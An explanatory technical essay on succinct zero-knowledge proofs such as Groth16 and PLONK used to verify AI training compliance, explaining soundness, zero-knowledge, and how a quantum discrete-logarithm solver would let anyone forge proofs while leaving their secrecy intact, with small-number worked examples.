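# Soundness and zero-knowledge of succinct proofs about AI training under quantum attack

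## What a proof about AI training says, and what it is built from

A succinct zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets someone verify a claim about a computation without seeing the data behind it. Cryptographers introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and blockchains have used short ones for about a decade, mostly to hide payments or compress long lists of transactions. Researchers now apply them to machine learning because an AI developer may have to show that a training run followed a rule but be unwilling to hand over the model or the data.

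A proof about AI training comes with two separate guarantees. Soundness means that nobody can make the checker accept a false claim, and zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Most of the very short proofs in use today rely on a mathematical problem about elliptic curves that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof for years needs to know whether both guarantees would then fail, or only one.

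### One training run and two rules

Suppose a developer trains a language model in 2027. A regulator has capped training at 10^26 arithmetic operations and banned one dataset, on engineering dangerous viruses. The developer claims that it kept to both rules and sends the regulator a proof. Cryptographers call the developer the prover and the regulator the verifier. They call the claim the statement, and the secret information that makes it true the witness.

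The verifier gets to see:

- a commitment to the finished weights and another to the training data (a commitment is a short value that fixes a file without showing it)
- the limit of 10^26 operations and a list of fingerprints of the banned files
- the training program, meaning the model's architecture, the update rule and the way of counting operations
- the result of the check, yes or no

The developer keeps the witness:

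- the weights themselves
- every training example
- whatever the run computed along the way, such as activations, gradients and the weights after each step
- the random numbers that went into the commitments

The full statement is roughly that there exist weights and data matching these commitments, such that the program turns the data into the weights within 10^26 operations and none of the data is on the banned list.

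Published designs divide public from hidden information in much the same way. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers only the later adjustment of a model, makes public only digests, budgets and the fact that the run satisfied a data policy. It hides the examples, the gradients and the optimizer's internal state. A design could also put the two rules in separate proofs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and auditors later request checks on what the provider committed to.

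A list of fingerprints catches only exact copies, so a developer who trained on reworded versions of the banned files could still prove the statement without cheating. The proof also doesn't show where the committed data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset, and excludes a provider who forges it from its threat model. Earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

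The regulator worries about false claims, and the developer worries about leaks. In *zkLLMPoT*, a system for proving facts about a trained language model, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) assume a malicious trainer, who may swap in other weights, change the architecture after the fact or report a score that the model never reached. They assume the auditor follows the procedure and reports the result correctly, but may still try to reconstruct the weights or the training data from whatever the developer sends. A short proof is easy to pass on, since anyone with a copy can check it, so the developer has to consider every later holder of the file as well as the regulator.

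### From a multiplication to an equation

A proof system works on equations in a finite field, which is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, with results wrapping around at p like the hours on a clock. Arithmetization is the translation of a program into such equations.

A single multiplication inside the model might be a weight of 0.75 times an input of −1.5, which gives −1.125. To remove the decimals and minus signs, the prover multiplies the weight and the input by a public scale, say 100, and writes a negative number −n as p − n. The weight becomes w = 75, the input u = p − 150 and the output v = p − 11,250. The equation to prove is w · u = v modulo p, which holds because 75(p − 150) = 75p − 11,250, and this equals p − 11,250 modulo p. The output is scaled by 10,000, so a few more equations have to round it back down to a scale of 100.

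Liang and colleagues use fixed-point numbers of this sort, so their proof is, strictly speaking, about a rounded copy of the weights. They accept this because equations for true floating-point arithmetic would require much more computation. For functions that do not reduce to a few multiplications, such as the softmax that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the prover looks up values in public tables.

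*All you wanted to know about Plonk*, a tutorial by the software company LambdaClass, uses a toy program with the same structure as the training claim. The program takes the public number 3 and a secret number e and returns 8, and the proof convinces the verifier that some e leads to that output. For the training run, e is the weights, the data and every intermediate value, and the number of equations is enormous because every training step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. Nobody has published a proof of a complete frontier training run, and the 2027 example assumes progress that hasn't happened yet.

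Arithmetization can also go wrong without a quantum attack. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, wanted to show that they had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves without publishing the circuit. They released its fingerprint and a proof that the circuit with that fingerprint had a certain size and gave correct answers on nine thousand random test inputs. According to Marin Ivezic (2026), in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, the security firm Trail of Bits then found bugs in the checking program and used them to make a valid proof of better figures than the real ones. Google patched the program, and the scientific conclusions stood. The proof system had worked correctly, but the program it was applied to had bugs. Similarly, if a regulator's program miscounts operations, a valid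 proof of staying under the limit is weak evidence that the limit was respected.

### What "succinct" buys

The regulator could check the developer's claim by repeating the training run, but it would need the weights, the data and as much computing power as the developer had. A succinct proof replaces all of this with a small file and a quick check. The file size and checking time grow much more slowly than the computation.

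The compression relies on the fact that two different polynomials differ almost everywhere, which Gabizon states at the start of *PLONK*, a talk on the proof system he helped to design. The prover packs all the values of the computation into a few polynomials so that all the equations hold exactly when two combinations of these polynomials are identical. The verifier then compares the combinations at one random point. Suppose the polynomials have degree 2^30, which is enough for about a billion equations, and the field has about 2^254 elements. Two different polynomials of that degree agree on at most 2^30 points, so a cheating prover passes the check with probability at most 2^30/2^254, or 2^−224. The prover has to fix its polynomials before it learns the point, or it could choose ones that agree there. Commitments prevent it from changing them afterwards.

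Groth16 and PLONK are the two best-known examples of a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends one file and the verifier doesn't need to ask any questions. Groth16 comes from *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), which reduced a proof to three group elements and a single equation to check. On BN254, a curve that many of these systems use, the three elements take 32, 32 and 64 bytes, 128 in total. A PLONK proof in its common form has nine curve points and six field elements of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. STARKs, which use hash functions instead of curves, are far larger. The pseudonymous blogger 0xsoftboi gives their size as tens to hundreds of kilobytes. At 100 kilobytes, a STARK is nearly 800 times the size of a Groth16 proof. That is a serious expense on a blockchain, where users pay for every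 byte, but a regulator could receive the proof as an email attachment.

Groth16 and the usual form of PLONK need public parameters, called the reference string. Somebody has to compute these from secret numbers, called the trapdoor, and must then destroy the secret numbers. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, notes that Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit, while PLONK can use one setup for all circuits. A Groth16 system would therefore need a new setup if the regulator changed its rule or the developer changed its architecture. PLONK can also work without a trapdoor. The online guide by 0xparti explains that PLONK's core stays the same if the designer replaces the pairing-based commitments with hash-based ones, but the proof becomes larger.

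### Curves, pairings, hashes and commitments

An elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates lie in a finite field and satisfy an equation such as Y² = X³ + 3. A fixed rule combines any two points into a third, which makes the points a group. Combining a public point g with itself x times gives a point written g^x, which is quick to compute even when x has 77 digits. Recovering x from g^x is the discrete logarithm problem, and on a good curve no known method for ordinary computers solves it in a useful time. The generic method takes about as many steps as the square root of the group's size. The record computations cited in *Brace for impact* (2025) include one on a 112-bit curve, which used game consoles, and one on a 113-bit curve, which used a cluster of programmable chips. BN254 has a group of about 254 bits, and every two extra bits double the work.

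A pairing is a map e that takes one point from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, such that e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(ab). It lets a verifier check a multiplication between numbers it cannot see. Suppose the prover publishes g^w, h^u and g^v for the weight, input and output of the example above. The verifier tests whether e(g^w, h^u) equals e(g^v, h). The left side is e(g, h)^(wu) and the right side is e(g, h)^v, so the test succeeds exactly when w · u = v in the field, provided the field's prime p is the size of the group. Groth16 extends this check to all the equations of a program at once.

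Pairings also give an attacker a second method, because they turn a discrete logarithm on the curve into one in the third group, where better algorithms exist. *Praxis* (2026), a paper on a related kind of encryption, cites an estimate of about 2^103 operations for this method on BN254, compared with roughly 2^127 on the curve itself. A billion machines each doing a trillion operations a second would need about 320 years to do 2^103 of them.

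A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find a file that matches a given fingerprint, or two files that share one. Hash functions have no group structure for an attacker to exploit, but they also have nothing like a pairing, which is partly why proofs built from them are longer.

A commitment uses one of these tools to fix secret data in advance. It is hiding if the short public value does not reveal the data, and binding if the prover cannot later open it to different data. The simplest version hashes the file together with a random number. Without the random number, the regulator could hash a dataset it suspected and compare the result with the developer's value. Similarly, if a weight w were rounded to one of a few hundred possible values, anyone could recover it from g^w by trying them all.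 PLONK normally uses the KZG (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg) commitment, which fixes an entire polynomial in a single curve point and lets the prover show the polynomial's value at any chosen place with one more point.

### What quantum computers change

Shor's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem. Given g and h = g^x, a quantum computer prepares two registers, a and b, that hold a vast number of values at once, and computes g^a · h^(−b), which equals g^(a − bx). Increasing a by x and b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the values repeat in a pattern that depends on x. A quantum Fourier transform turns this pattern into measurements from which an ordinary computer works out x. The algorithm works equally well in the third group of a pairing. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a 256-bit curve of the kind Bitcoin uses could be broken within minutes with about 1,200 error-corrected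 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that dominate the running time), on fewer than half a million physical qubits. They have not done the same calculation for BN254, but expect it to need only moderately more resources. Estimates keep falling. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack into 102 shorter runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates each, though this increases the total work. Larger curves would not help for long, since the number of gates grows only with the cube of the curve's bit length, according to *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023). A machine that can run the attack in practical time is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC, and none exists yet. Ivezic points to QuEra's demonstration of up to 96 error-corrected qubits on 448 atoms, but warns that qubit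 counts are little guide to whether errors can be kept low over tens of millions of operations, and declines to name a year for a CRQC.

Grover's search, the main quantum attack on hash functions, is a much weaker tool. It finds one item among N in about √N steps, so finding a file that matches a given 256-bit fingerprint takes 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, which is still infeasible. The practical gain is even smaller. Babbush and colleagues studied Bitcoin mining, which is a search for inputs with an unusually small SHA-256 value, and found that the overhead of quantum error correction cancels nearly all of the speedup. The search is also hard to split up, since a hundred quantum machines finish only ten times sooner than one. Even a quantum computer that could evaluate SHA-256 in a millionth of a second would mine more than a hundred times slower than one popular mining machine, and under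 realistic assumptions it would be more than ten orders of magnitude slower still. A designer who wants a wider margin can also lengthen the fingerprint to 384 bits, which raises Grover's search to about 2^192 steps.

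## Soundness and zero-knowledge defined, and why a short proof cannot guarantee both absolutely

A CRQC can undermine only guarantees that depend on some computation being too hard to carry out. Other guarantees hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Telling the two kinds apart requires the exact definitions, which specify the attackers each guarantee covers.

A proof system of the kind in the 2027 example consists of three algorithms:

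- Setup takes a security parameter λ, often 128, and outputs the reference string and the trapdoor.
- Prove takes the reference string, a statement x and a witness w, and outputs a proof.
- Verify takes the reference string, x and the proof, and outputs yes or no.

A fixed rule determines which witnesses fit which statements. In the example, w fits x if its weights and data meet every condition in the developer's claim. A statement is true if at least one witness fits it.

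### Soundness and knowledge soundness

A system is sound if any cheating prover has only a negligible probability of producing a false statement together with a proof that the verifier accepts. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/λ^c for every constant c once λ is large enough, and 2^−λ is the usual example. The prover sees the reference string before it picks its statement. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2017) includes this order in its definition, which it calls adaptive soundness. This definition suits the training example because the developer makes the commitments and so partly writes its own statement.

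Soundness alone would be of very little use to the regulator, however, because it guarantees only that some fitting witness exists. If the commitments are 256-bit fingerprints, an astronomical number of possible datasets share each fingerprint, and the same is true of weight files. Almost certainly, at least one of the datasets matching the developer's commitment is harmless, though probably gibberish, and the program turns it into weights with the right fingerprint. The statement would then be true even for a developer who trained on the banned files.

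Knowledge soundness closes this gap. It requires that for every efficient prover there is an algorithm, called an extractor, that outputs a witness when given the prover's code and random choices. The probability that the verifier accepts but the extracted witness is invalid must be negligible. Bitansky and colleagues give the example of a client who keeps only the fingerprint of a database stored by an untrusted company. If the company proves a claim about the database, it must know a file with that fingerprint for which the claim holds, because the extractor can obtain such a file from it. This has to be the client's own file, since otherwise someone would have found two files with the same fingerprint. The same reasoning applies to the regulator, and it relies on both knowledge soundness and the binding property of the commitment.

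### Zero-knowledge

The definition of zero-knowledge uses an algorithm called a simulator, which receives the reference string, the trapdoor and a true statement, but no witness, and outputs a proof. The system is zero-knowledge if simulated proofs look like real ones. The simulator never had the weights or the data, so its proofs can't contain anything about them beyond what the statement already reveals, and neither can real proofs that look the same. The guide *(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs* formalizes the property this way for systems with a setup.

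Both promises come in three strengths.

| | Soundness | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No prover ever gets a false statement accepted | Simulated and real proofs have exactly the same distribution |
| Statistical | Even a prover with unlimited computing power succeeds with only negligible probability | The distributions differ by a negligible amount, so no test can tell them apart, however long it runs |
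| Computational | A prover limited to polynomial time succeeds with only negligible probability | No test limited to polynomial time can tell them apart |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of λ. The "amount" by which two distributions differ is the largest gap, over all possible tests, between the chance that a real proof passes and the chance that a simulated one does. If that gap is 2^−128 and half of all real proofs pass some test, then half of all simulated ones also pass it, to within 2^−128. This holds for any amount of computing power, classical or quantum.

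Perfect soundness is rarely worth having. Aiello and Håstad note in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds* that interactive proofs with perfect soundness can prove no more than ordinary written proofs that a computer checks line by line. Designers therefore accept a tiny chance that a false claim passes.

Ong and Vadhan (2007) point out in *Zero Knowledge and Soundness are Symmetric* that soundness concerns only false statements and zero-knowledge only true ones. The definition of zero-knowledge therefore does not guarantee secrecy to a developer who forges a proof of a false claim.

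### Why the simulator doesn't break soundness

Soundness and zero-knowledge are compatible even though a simulator can make convincing proofs without a witness, because a cheating prover can't fool the verifier by running the simulator. A protocol small enough to follow by hand shows why. Fortnow uses it as his main example in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* and credits it to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson.

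A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs, G1 and G2, are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. The prover claims that G1 and G2 are isomorphic and wants to keep the relabelling secret.

1. The prover relabels G1 at random and sends the result, G.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to get G either from G1 or from G2.
3. The prover sends the relabelling, and the verifier checks it.

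If G1 and G2 are not isomorphic, G can match at most one of them, so the verifier catches a cheater at least half the time in each round. After twenty rounds, a cheater has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected, regardless of computing power.

The simulator tosses the coin first. If it gets 2, it relabels G2 at random, calls the result G, and writes down a conversation in which the verifier asks about G2. When the graphs are isomorphic, these conversations have the same distribution as genuine ones, so the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge. When the graphs aren't isomorphic, the simulator still writes convincing conversations, because it picks the question before it chooses G, while a real prover has to send G before the verifier asks.

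The extractor's own privilege is that it can rewind the prover. It lets the prover send G, asks about G1, rewinds to just after G was sent, and asks about G2. Together, the two answers give the mapping from G1 to G2, which is the secret. A verifier in a real run gets only one of the answers. A cheat sheet published by Monero, the cryptocurrency project, similarly explains that the extractor doesn't break zero-knowledge and the simulator doesn't break soundness, because each uses abilities that nobody has in a normal run.

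In a non-interactive proof the verifier asks no questions, so the simulator needs some other advantage over a real prover. In Groth16 that advantage is the trapdoor, which no real prover should have. Anyone who recovered the trapdoor from the reference string by solving discrete logarithms could use the simulator to forge proofs.

In other systems, the prover computes the questions with a hash function, so the verifier doesn't have to send them. In the graph protocol, the prover could send 128 graphs at once and use the first 128 bits of their joint hash as the coin tosses. A cheater would have to guess all 128 bits in advance, which takes about 2^128 attempts. In the security analysis, cryptographers replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary table that returns a random value for each new input. They let the simulator fill in the table, so it can choose the questions first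 and then enter them as the hash of its graphs, which a real prover can't do with SHA-256.

### Proofs and arguments

In cryptography, a "proof" in the strict sense has statistical soundness, meaning that even a prover with unlimited computing power can't cheat except with negligible probability. A system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is called an argument, a notion that goes back to *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988). Groth16, PLONK and STARKs are all arguments (the A in SNARK), although nearly everyone calls their output a proof.

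According to Justin Thaler of Georgetown University, an argument system permits "proofs" of false statements as long as finding them takes an enormous amount of computing power. In Groth16, for example, the verifier checks one equation in the proof's three group elements. For any statement and any choice of the first two elements, exactly one value of the third satisfies the equation. On the BN254 curve, every statement, true or false, therefore has about 2^508 accepted proofs. The verifier is protected because a random triple passes with probability of only about 2^−254, and no better way to find a proof of a false statement is known without the trapdoor.

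PLONK's weak point is its polynomial commitment. The random check described earlier, which a cheater passes with probability 2^−224, is a statistical guarantee, but it holds only if the prover has already fixed its polynomials. A KZG commitment is a single curve point with about 2^254 possible values. Each coefficient of a polynomial also has about 2^254 possible values, so among polynomials with a billion coefficients, a vast number share every commitment. The commitment binds the prover to one polynomial only because it is hard to find two that share a commitment.

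### Why a short proof has to be an argument

A cleverer design probably couldn't make short proofs absolutely sound. Suppose every true statement, whatever its length, had a 1,024-bit proof that the verifier accepted, and no false statement did. Then anyone could settle any statement by running the verifier on all 2^1,024 possible proofs. This would take far too long in practice, but 2^1,024 is a fixed number, so the total time would grow with the length of the statement only as fast as the verifier's time does. That would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which hardly anyone believes.

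The simple argument doesn't cover proofs in which the parties exchange several messages or the verifier tolerates a small error. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) cover both in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*. They show that if a problem has an interactive proof in which the prover sends only b bits, its false instances also have an interactive proof, with a constant number of rounds and a complexity that grows exponentially only in b. Suppose an NP-complete problem, one to which every problem in NP can be translated, had an interactive proof in which the prover sent only about log n bits for a statement of length n, in a constant number of messages. Then the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever harder classes of problems that starts with P and NP, and most complexity theorists expect the classes to be distinct. A proof whose length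 is some power of log n, which is roughly what "succinct" means, would imply a slightly weaker collapse.

The result assumes soundness against a prover with unlimited power, and it concerns general-purpose systems and statements of growing size. It doesn't prove that a particular 128-byte proof system for a particular program must accept proofs of false statements. Goldreich and colleagues say the situation is "dramatically different" for arguments. Joe Kilian had already shown that if strong collision-resistant hash functions exist, short arguments exist for everything in NP.

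Succinct non-interactive arguments for all but nearly trivial problems also need a reference string chosen at random beforehand or a random oracle, as Bitansky and colleagues explain. Without either, a fixed string of bits would pass as a proof of some false statement. The formal definitions allow an attacker to have that string stored in advance, leaving nothing to compute.

Even with a reference string, soundness depends on more than the hardness of discrete logarithms. An assumption is falsifiable if one can state it as a game in which a referee can efficiently check whether the attacker has won. "Nobody can find x from g^x" is falsifiable because the referee can check x. According to Bitansky and colleagues, Gentry and Wichs showed that no standard proof can establish the soundness of a succinct non-interactive argument from a falsifiable assumption. A standard proof here is one that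 uses any successful cheater as a subroutine to win the game. Designers instead rely on knowledge assumptions, under which anyone who can output group elements of a certain form must "know" the numbers behind them. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can break Groth16's soundness, but nobody has proved that Groth16 is sound as long as discrete logarithms are hard.

### Why even a long proof can't have both

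If the regulator accepted a proof of any length, soundness could be statistical. Zero-knowledge would then have to give way, according to an argument with four premises:

1. A general-purpose proof system can handle NP-complete problems.
2. If a problem has a proof system that is both statistically sound and statistically zero-knowledge, it also has a short interactive proof for its false statements.
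3. If an NP-complete problem had short interactive proofs for its false statements, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.
4. The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

The first premise is true of any system that accepts arbitrary programs, as Groth16 and PLONK do. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved the third. Only the fourth is a conjecture, and most complexity theorists would be very surprised to see it refuted.

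Fortnow supplied the second premise. He considered running the simulator on a false statement, where the definition of zero-knowledge doesn't restrict its output. If the simulator produces garbage or a conversation in which the verifier rejects, the verifier can see for itself that the statement is false. If it produces a conversation in which the verifier accepts, it must have used its knowledge of the verifier's coins, because the system is statistically sound and no real prover could achieve this often. An all-powerful prover can then show that the statement is false by guessing the coins better than would be possible if the statement were true. In the graph example, the verifier secretly picks G1 or G2, relabels it at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can only guess. If they aren't, it is right every time, and after twenty correct answers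 the verifier can be confident that the graphs are not isomorphic.

Aiello and Håstad proved a companion result, that true statements of such problems also have a two-round interactive proof. Håstad (1993), in *Perfect zero knowledge in AM ∩ co-AM*, reports that someone had found an error in Fortnow's published proof, which left the paper with Aiello as the only published proof of both results. Neither result needs a cryptographic assumption, and both apply even if the proof is zero-knowledge only against a verifier that follows the rules. They therefore also apply to proofs that use a reference string, since the verifier could run the setup itself and send the string as its first message, making the proof interactive.

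The theorems apply only to statistical zero-knowledge and provers with unlimited power. Aiello and Håstad remark that their method fails for computational zero-knowledge, since the simulator may then exploit the verifier's coins even when the statement is true. Fortnow says that his result doesn't apply to arguments, in which the prover has limited power, and cites Brassard and Crépeau's perfectly zero-knowledge protocol for an NP-complete problem. Narrow problems can also be exceptions, such as graph isomorphism, which has both guarantees in full and which nobody has shown to be NP-complete. No theorem rules out that a particular training rule is also an exception, but a system that handles any rule a regulator might write can't rely on that.

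### The same conflict in a commitment

Commitments have a similar limit, which can be proved without a conjecture. If a commitment is perfectly hiding, every message leads to the same distribution of public values, so a public value that came from one message could also have come from any other with a different random number. A sender with unlimited computing power can find that random number and open the commitment to the other message, so the commitment isn't perfectly binding. Conversely, if each public value can come from only one message, a receiver with unlimited computing power can find that message by trying all messages and random numbers, so the commitment isn't perfectly hiding.

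In a toy group with 11 elements, exponents wrap around at 11. Let g and h = g^3 be public. To commit to the message 4 with the random number 2, the sender publishes g^4 · h^2 = g^10. The receiver learns nothing about the message, however powerful its computers are, because each of the eleven possible messages gives g^10 with exactly one random number. But a sender who knows that h = g^3 can claim to have committed to 7 with the random number 1, since 7 + 3 · 1 is also 10. On a real curve, finding the exponent that relates h to g is a discrete logarithm problem.

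The textbook *Cryptography* shows how a commitment of this kind determines the strengths of a protocol. In its example, the prover claims that it can color a graph with three colors so that joined points always differ. Deciding whether such a coloring exists is an NP-complete problem. In each round, the prover shuffles the colors, commits to the color of every point, and opens the two ends of whichever line the verifier picks. If no valid coloring exists and the graph has m lines, the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/m in each round, and λm rounds reduce the prover's chance of avoiding detection to about e^−λ. With commitments that hide unconditionally, the protocol is a perfectly zero-knowledge argument, but its soundness fails if someone can compute discrete logarithms. Commitments that bind unconditionally make soundness statistical, and secrecy then depends on the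 hard problem instead.

### What the designer can choose

In a long, interactive protocol, the designer can therefore choose whether soundness or zero-knowledge holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Ong and Vadhan note that under widely believed assumptions every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge protocol, and that either guarantee can be statistical. Absolute soundness may require more rounds of communication, however. Katz showed that unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, NP-complete problems have no four-round zero-knowledge proofs with absolute soundness, even if the secrecy is only computational. His theorem covers only simulators that treat the verifier as a black box.

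The soundness of a succinct proof has to be computational, because of the limits on short proofs, so the designer can only choose whether secrecy also depends on a hard problem. Groth16 and PLONK make secrecy unconditional, provided that the prover blinds the proof correctly. If someone finds a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms or builds a CRQC, Groth16 and PLONK lose their soundness but keep their secrecy.

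A computational guarantee can therefore stop holding as attackers' computers improve. Discrete logarithms on a well-chosen elliptic curve are out of reach for polynomial-time attackers only while those attackers have classical computers, because Shor's algorithm computes them in polynomial time on a quantum computer. A statistical guarantee does not depend on the attacker's computer, so it needs no revision.

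### Two hard cases

Suppose the developer sends the regulator its weights, its data and the random numbers in its commitments, and the regulator reruns the training and checks everything. This is knowledge-sound, because the extractor only has to read the message. But it isn't zero-knowledge, because a simulator would have to produce the weights from the public statement alone, which the hiding property of the commitments prevents. Monero's cheat sheet uses this case to show that a proof of knowledge need not be zero-knowledge.

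A short proof can also fail to be zero-knowledge, though less visibly. A Groth16 proof made without blinding is still only 128 bytes long, far too short to contain a model. But it is a fixed function of the witness, so anyone with a short list of candidate witnesses can test each one, as with a commitment made without a random number.

Suppose the verifier accepts every file and the developer sends an empty one. The simulator also outputs an empty file, so this system is perfectly zero-knowledge, and honest developers always pass. But dishonest developers always pass too, so the system is not sound. Groth16 has much the same problem if its trapdoor leaks. Honest proofs still have exactly the same distribution as simulated ones, so they are as secret as before, but a regulator has no reason to believe a new proof received after the leak, since anyone with the trapdoor could have made it without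 training anything.

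## How a discrete-logarithm solver forges Groth16 and PLONK proofs

A CRQC could calculate the trapdoor from the reference string, which every prover and verifier can download, and anyone with the trapdoor can run the simulator.

The definition of zero-knowledge only requires the simulator to produce convincing proofs of true statements, but the simulators of Groth16 and PLONK also produce them for false ones. They almost certainly have to, because otherwise anyone could make a reference string, keep the trapdoor, and solve NP-complete problems quickly by checking whether the simulated proof of a statement passes.

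### Groth16 with small numbers

In these examples, exponents wrap around at 101 instead of at a 254-bit prime. A Groth16 proof consists of three points, g^a, h^b and g^c, where g and h are public points in the two groups that the pairing combines. The verifier uses pairings to check an equation between exponents that it cannot see:

a · b = αβ + vγ + cδ

The setup generates the secret numbers α, β, γ and δ, and the reference string contains them only in forms such as g^α and h^δ. The number v represents the statement. In the 2027 example, the verifier would compute g^v from the developer's two commitments, the limit of 10^26 operations and the fingerprints of the banned files, using public points that encode the training program. A prover who doesn't know the secrets can only combine points from the reference string, which are constructed so that, as far as anyone knows, the prover needs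 a valid witness to satisfy the equation.

Let α = 5, β = 6, γ = 7, δ = 3 and v = 20. A forger who knows the secrets needs three steps:

1. Choose any a and b, say 11 and 13. Their product is 143, which is 42 modulo 101.
2. Add up the fixed terms. αβ + vγ is 30 + 140 = 170, which is 69 modulo 101.
3. Solve for c. The equation requires 3c = 42 − 69 = −27, which is 74 modulo 101, so c = 92, because 3 · 92 = 276 = 2 · 101 + 74.

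The forger sends g^11, h^13 and g^92, computed without any weights or training data, and the verifier accepts. If the developer had broken the limit and its false statement gave v = 55 instead, the forger could keep the same a and b, set c = 44, and the proof would still pass. A real proof of a training run would take an enormous amount of computation, but a laptop can forge one in a fraction of a second.

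The forger can succeed with even less information, knowing only the ratio γ/δ. It copies g^α and h^β from the reference string and uses them as the first two elements of the proof. Then a · b equals αβ, and the rest of the equation becomes vγ + cδ = 0. The ratio is 36 here because 3 · 36 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The forger raises the public point g^v to the power −36, which gives g^c with c = 88. The equation balances because 20 · 7 + 88 · 3 = 404 = 4 · 101.

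Hackers have already used this shortcut without a quantum computer. According to *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a post by the auditing firm zkSecurity, the developers of two blockchain applications skipped the last step of the Groth16 setup. This left γ and δ equal, so the ratio was 1 and anyone could take c = −v to forge a proof that satisfied the correct verification equation. An attacker took all 2.9 ether from Veil, a pool for anonymous payments, in 29 fake withdrawals. Friendly hackers removed about $1.4 million from Foom, a lottery, before a thief could.

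### False openings in PLONK

PLONK's KZG commitment to a polynomial f is the point g^(f(τ)), where τ is the trapdoor. The reference string contains g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, so a prover can compute the commitment without knowing τ.

The polynomial X − z divides f(X) − y exactly when f(z) = y. To show that f(z) = y, the prover computes the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − z) and sends g^(q(τ)) as the proof. The verifier checks in the exponents that f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − z).

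Let f(X) = 4X + 2 and τ = 10, so f(τ) = 42 and the commitment is g^42. The honest value at 3 is f(3) = 14. Since f(X) − 14 = 4(X − 3), the quotient is 4 and the proof is g^4. The check succeeds because 42 − 14 = 4 · (10 − 3).

Now suppose the prover claims that f(3) = 99. Dividing f(X) − 99 by X − 3 gives 4 with a remainder of −85, which is 16 modulo 101. The quotient 4 + 16/(X − 3) isn't a polynomial, so the prover can't build it from the powers of τ in the reference string. But a forger who knows that τ = 10 can evaluate it at that point, getting 4 + 16/7 = 4 + 60 = 64 modulo 101, and send g^64. The left side of the check is 42 − 99 = −57, or 44 modulo 101, and the right side is 64 · 7 = 448, which is also 44, so the false opening passes.

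Ivezic explains in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* that KZG is binding under the d-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly that nobody can compute a point such as g^(1/(τ − z)) from the reference string. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can find τ and then compute the point.

A prover who can make false openings can forge a whole PLONK proof. Suppose a program has two steps, and in each step a left input times a right input must equal an output. The prover commits to polynomials l, r and o, whose values at X = 1 and X = −1 are the left inputs, right inputs and outputs of the two steps. The program's equations hold exactly when l(X) · r(X) − o(X) is a multiple of X² − 1, so the prover also commits to the multiplier t(X). A hash of the commitments then gives a random point, say 3, and the verifier checks that l(3) · r(3) − o(3) = 8 · t(3).

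The forger commits to arbitrary values. After seeing the random point, it claims that l(3) = 2, r(3) = 5 and o(3) = 9. It then needs 8 · t(3) = 1, so it claims that t(3) = 38, because 8 · 38 = 304 = 3 · 101 + 1. All four claims may be false, but the forger can open each commitment to the value it needs with one division by τ − 3. The full PLONK check has more terms, including one for the public statement, and combines the openings into two, but the forgery works the same way. The forger doesn't need to break the hash function or guess the random point, because it chooses the claimed values after the point is known.

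### Which logarithms the attacker needs

For PLONK with KZG, one discrete logarithm is enough. The attacker takes g and g^τ from the reference string and solves for τ.

One discrete logarithm is also enough for Groth16, because the shortcut above uses only the ratio γ/δ. The popular setup program snarkjs always sets γ to 1, so the attacker only needs δ. It publishes δ as an exponent in both groups, so the attacker can pick the group with the smaller coordinates. Knowing γ alone can't be enough to forge proofs in snarkjs setups, since γ is publicly known, although a reply in *NIZK arguments for QAP GRO16 proof simulation*, a forum thread started by the user vladyslavmunin, says that a malicious prover could do so with either γ or δ.

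Solving for δ breaks only one program, because each Groth16 program has its own δ. A forger can break many programs by solving for a different secret, one used in the first of the setup's two phases. That phase produces the powers of a secret number, much like KZG's τ, and many programs can share it. Groth16 relies on a division of polynomials that leaves no remainder when the witness is valid. A forger who knows the shared secret can start from an arbitrary witness and divide numbers instead, as in the KZG example. The forger doesn't need to find δ, because the points needed for the forgery already include the factor 1/δ. One logarithm therefore breaks every Groth16 program that used the same first phase, just as one logarithm breaks every PLONK program that uses the same reference string.

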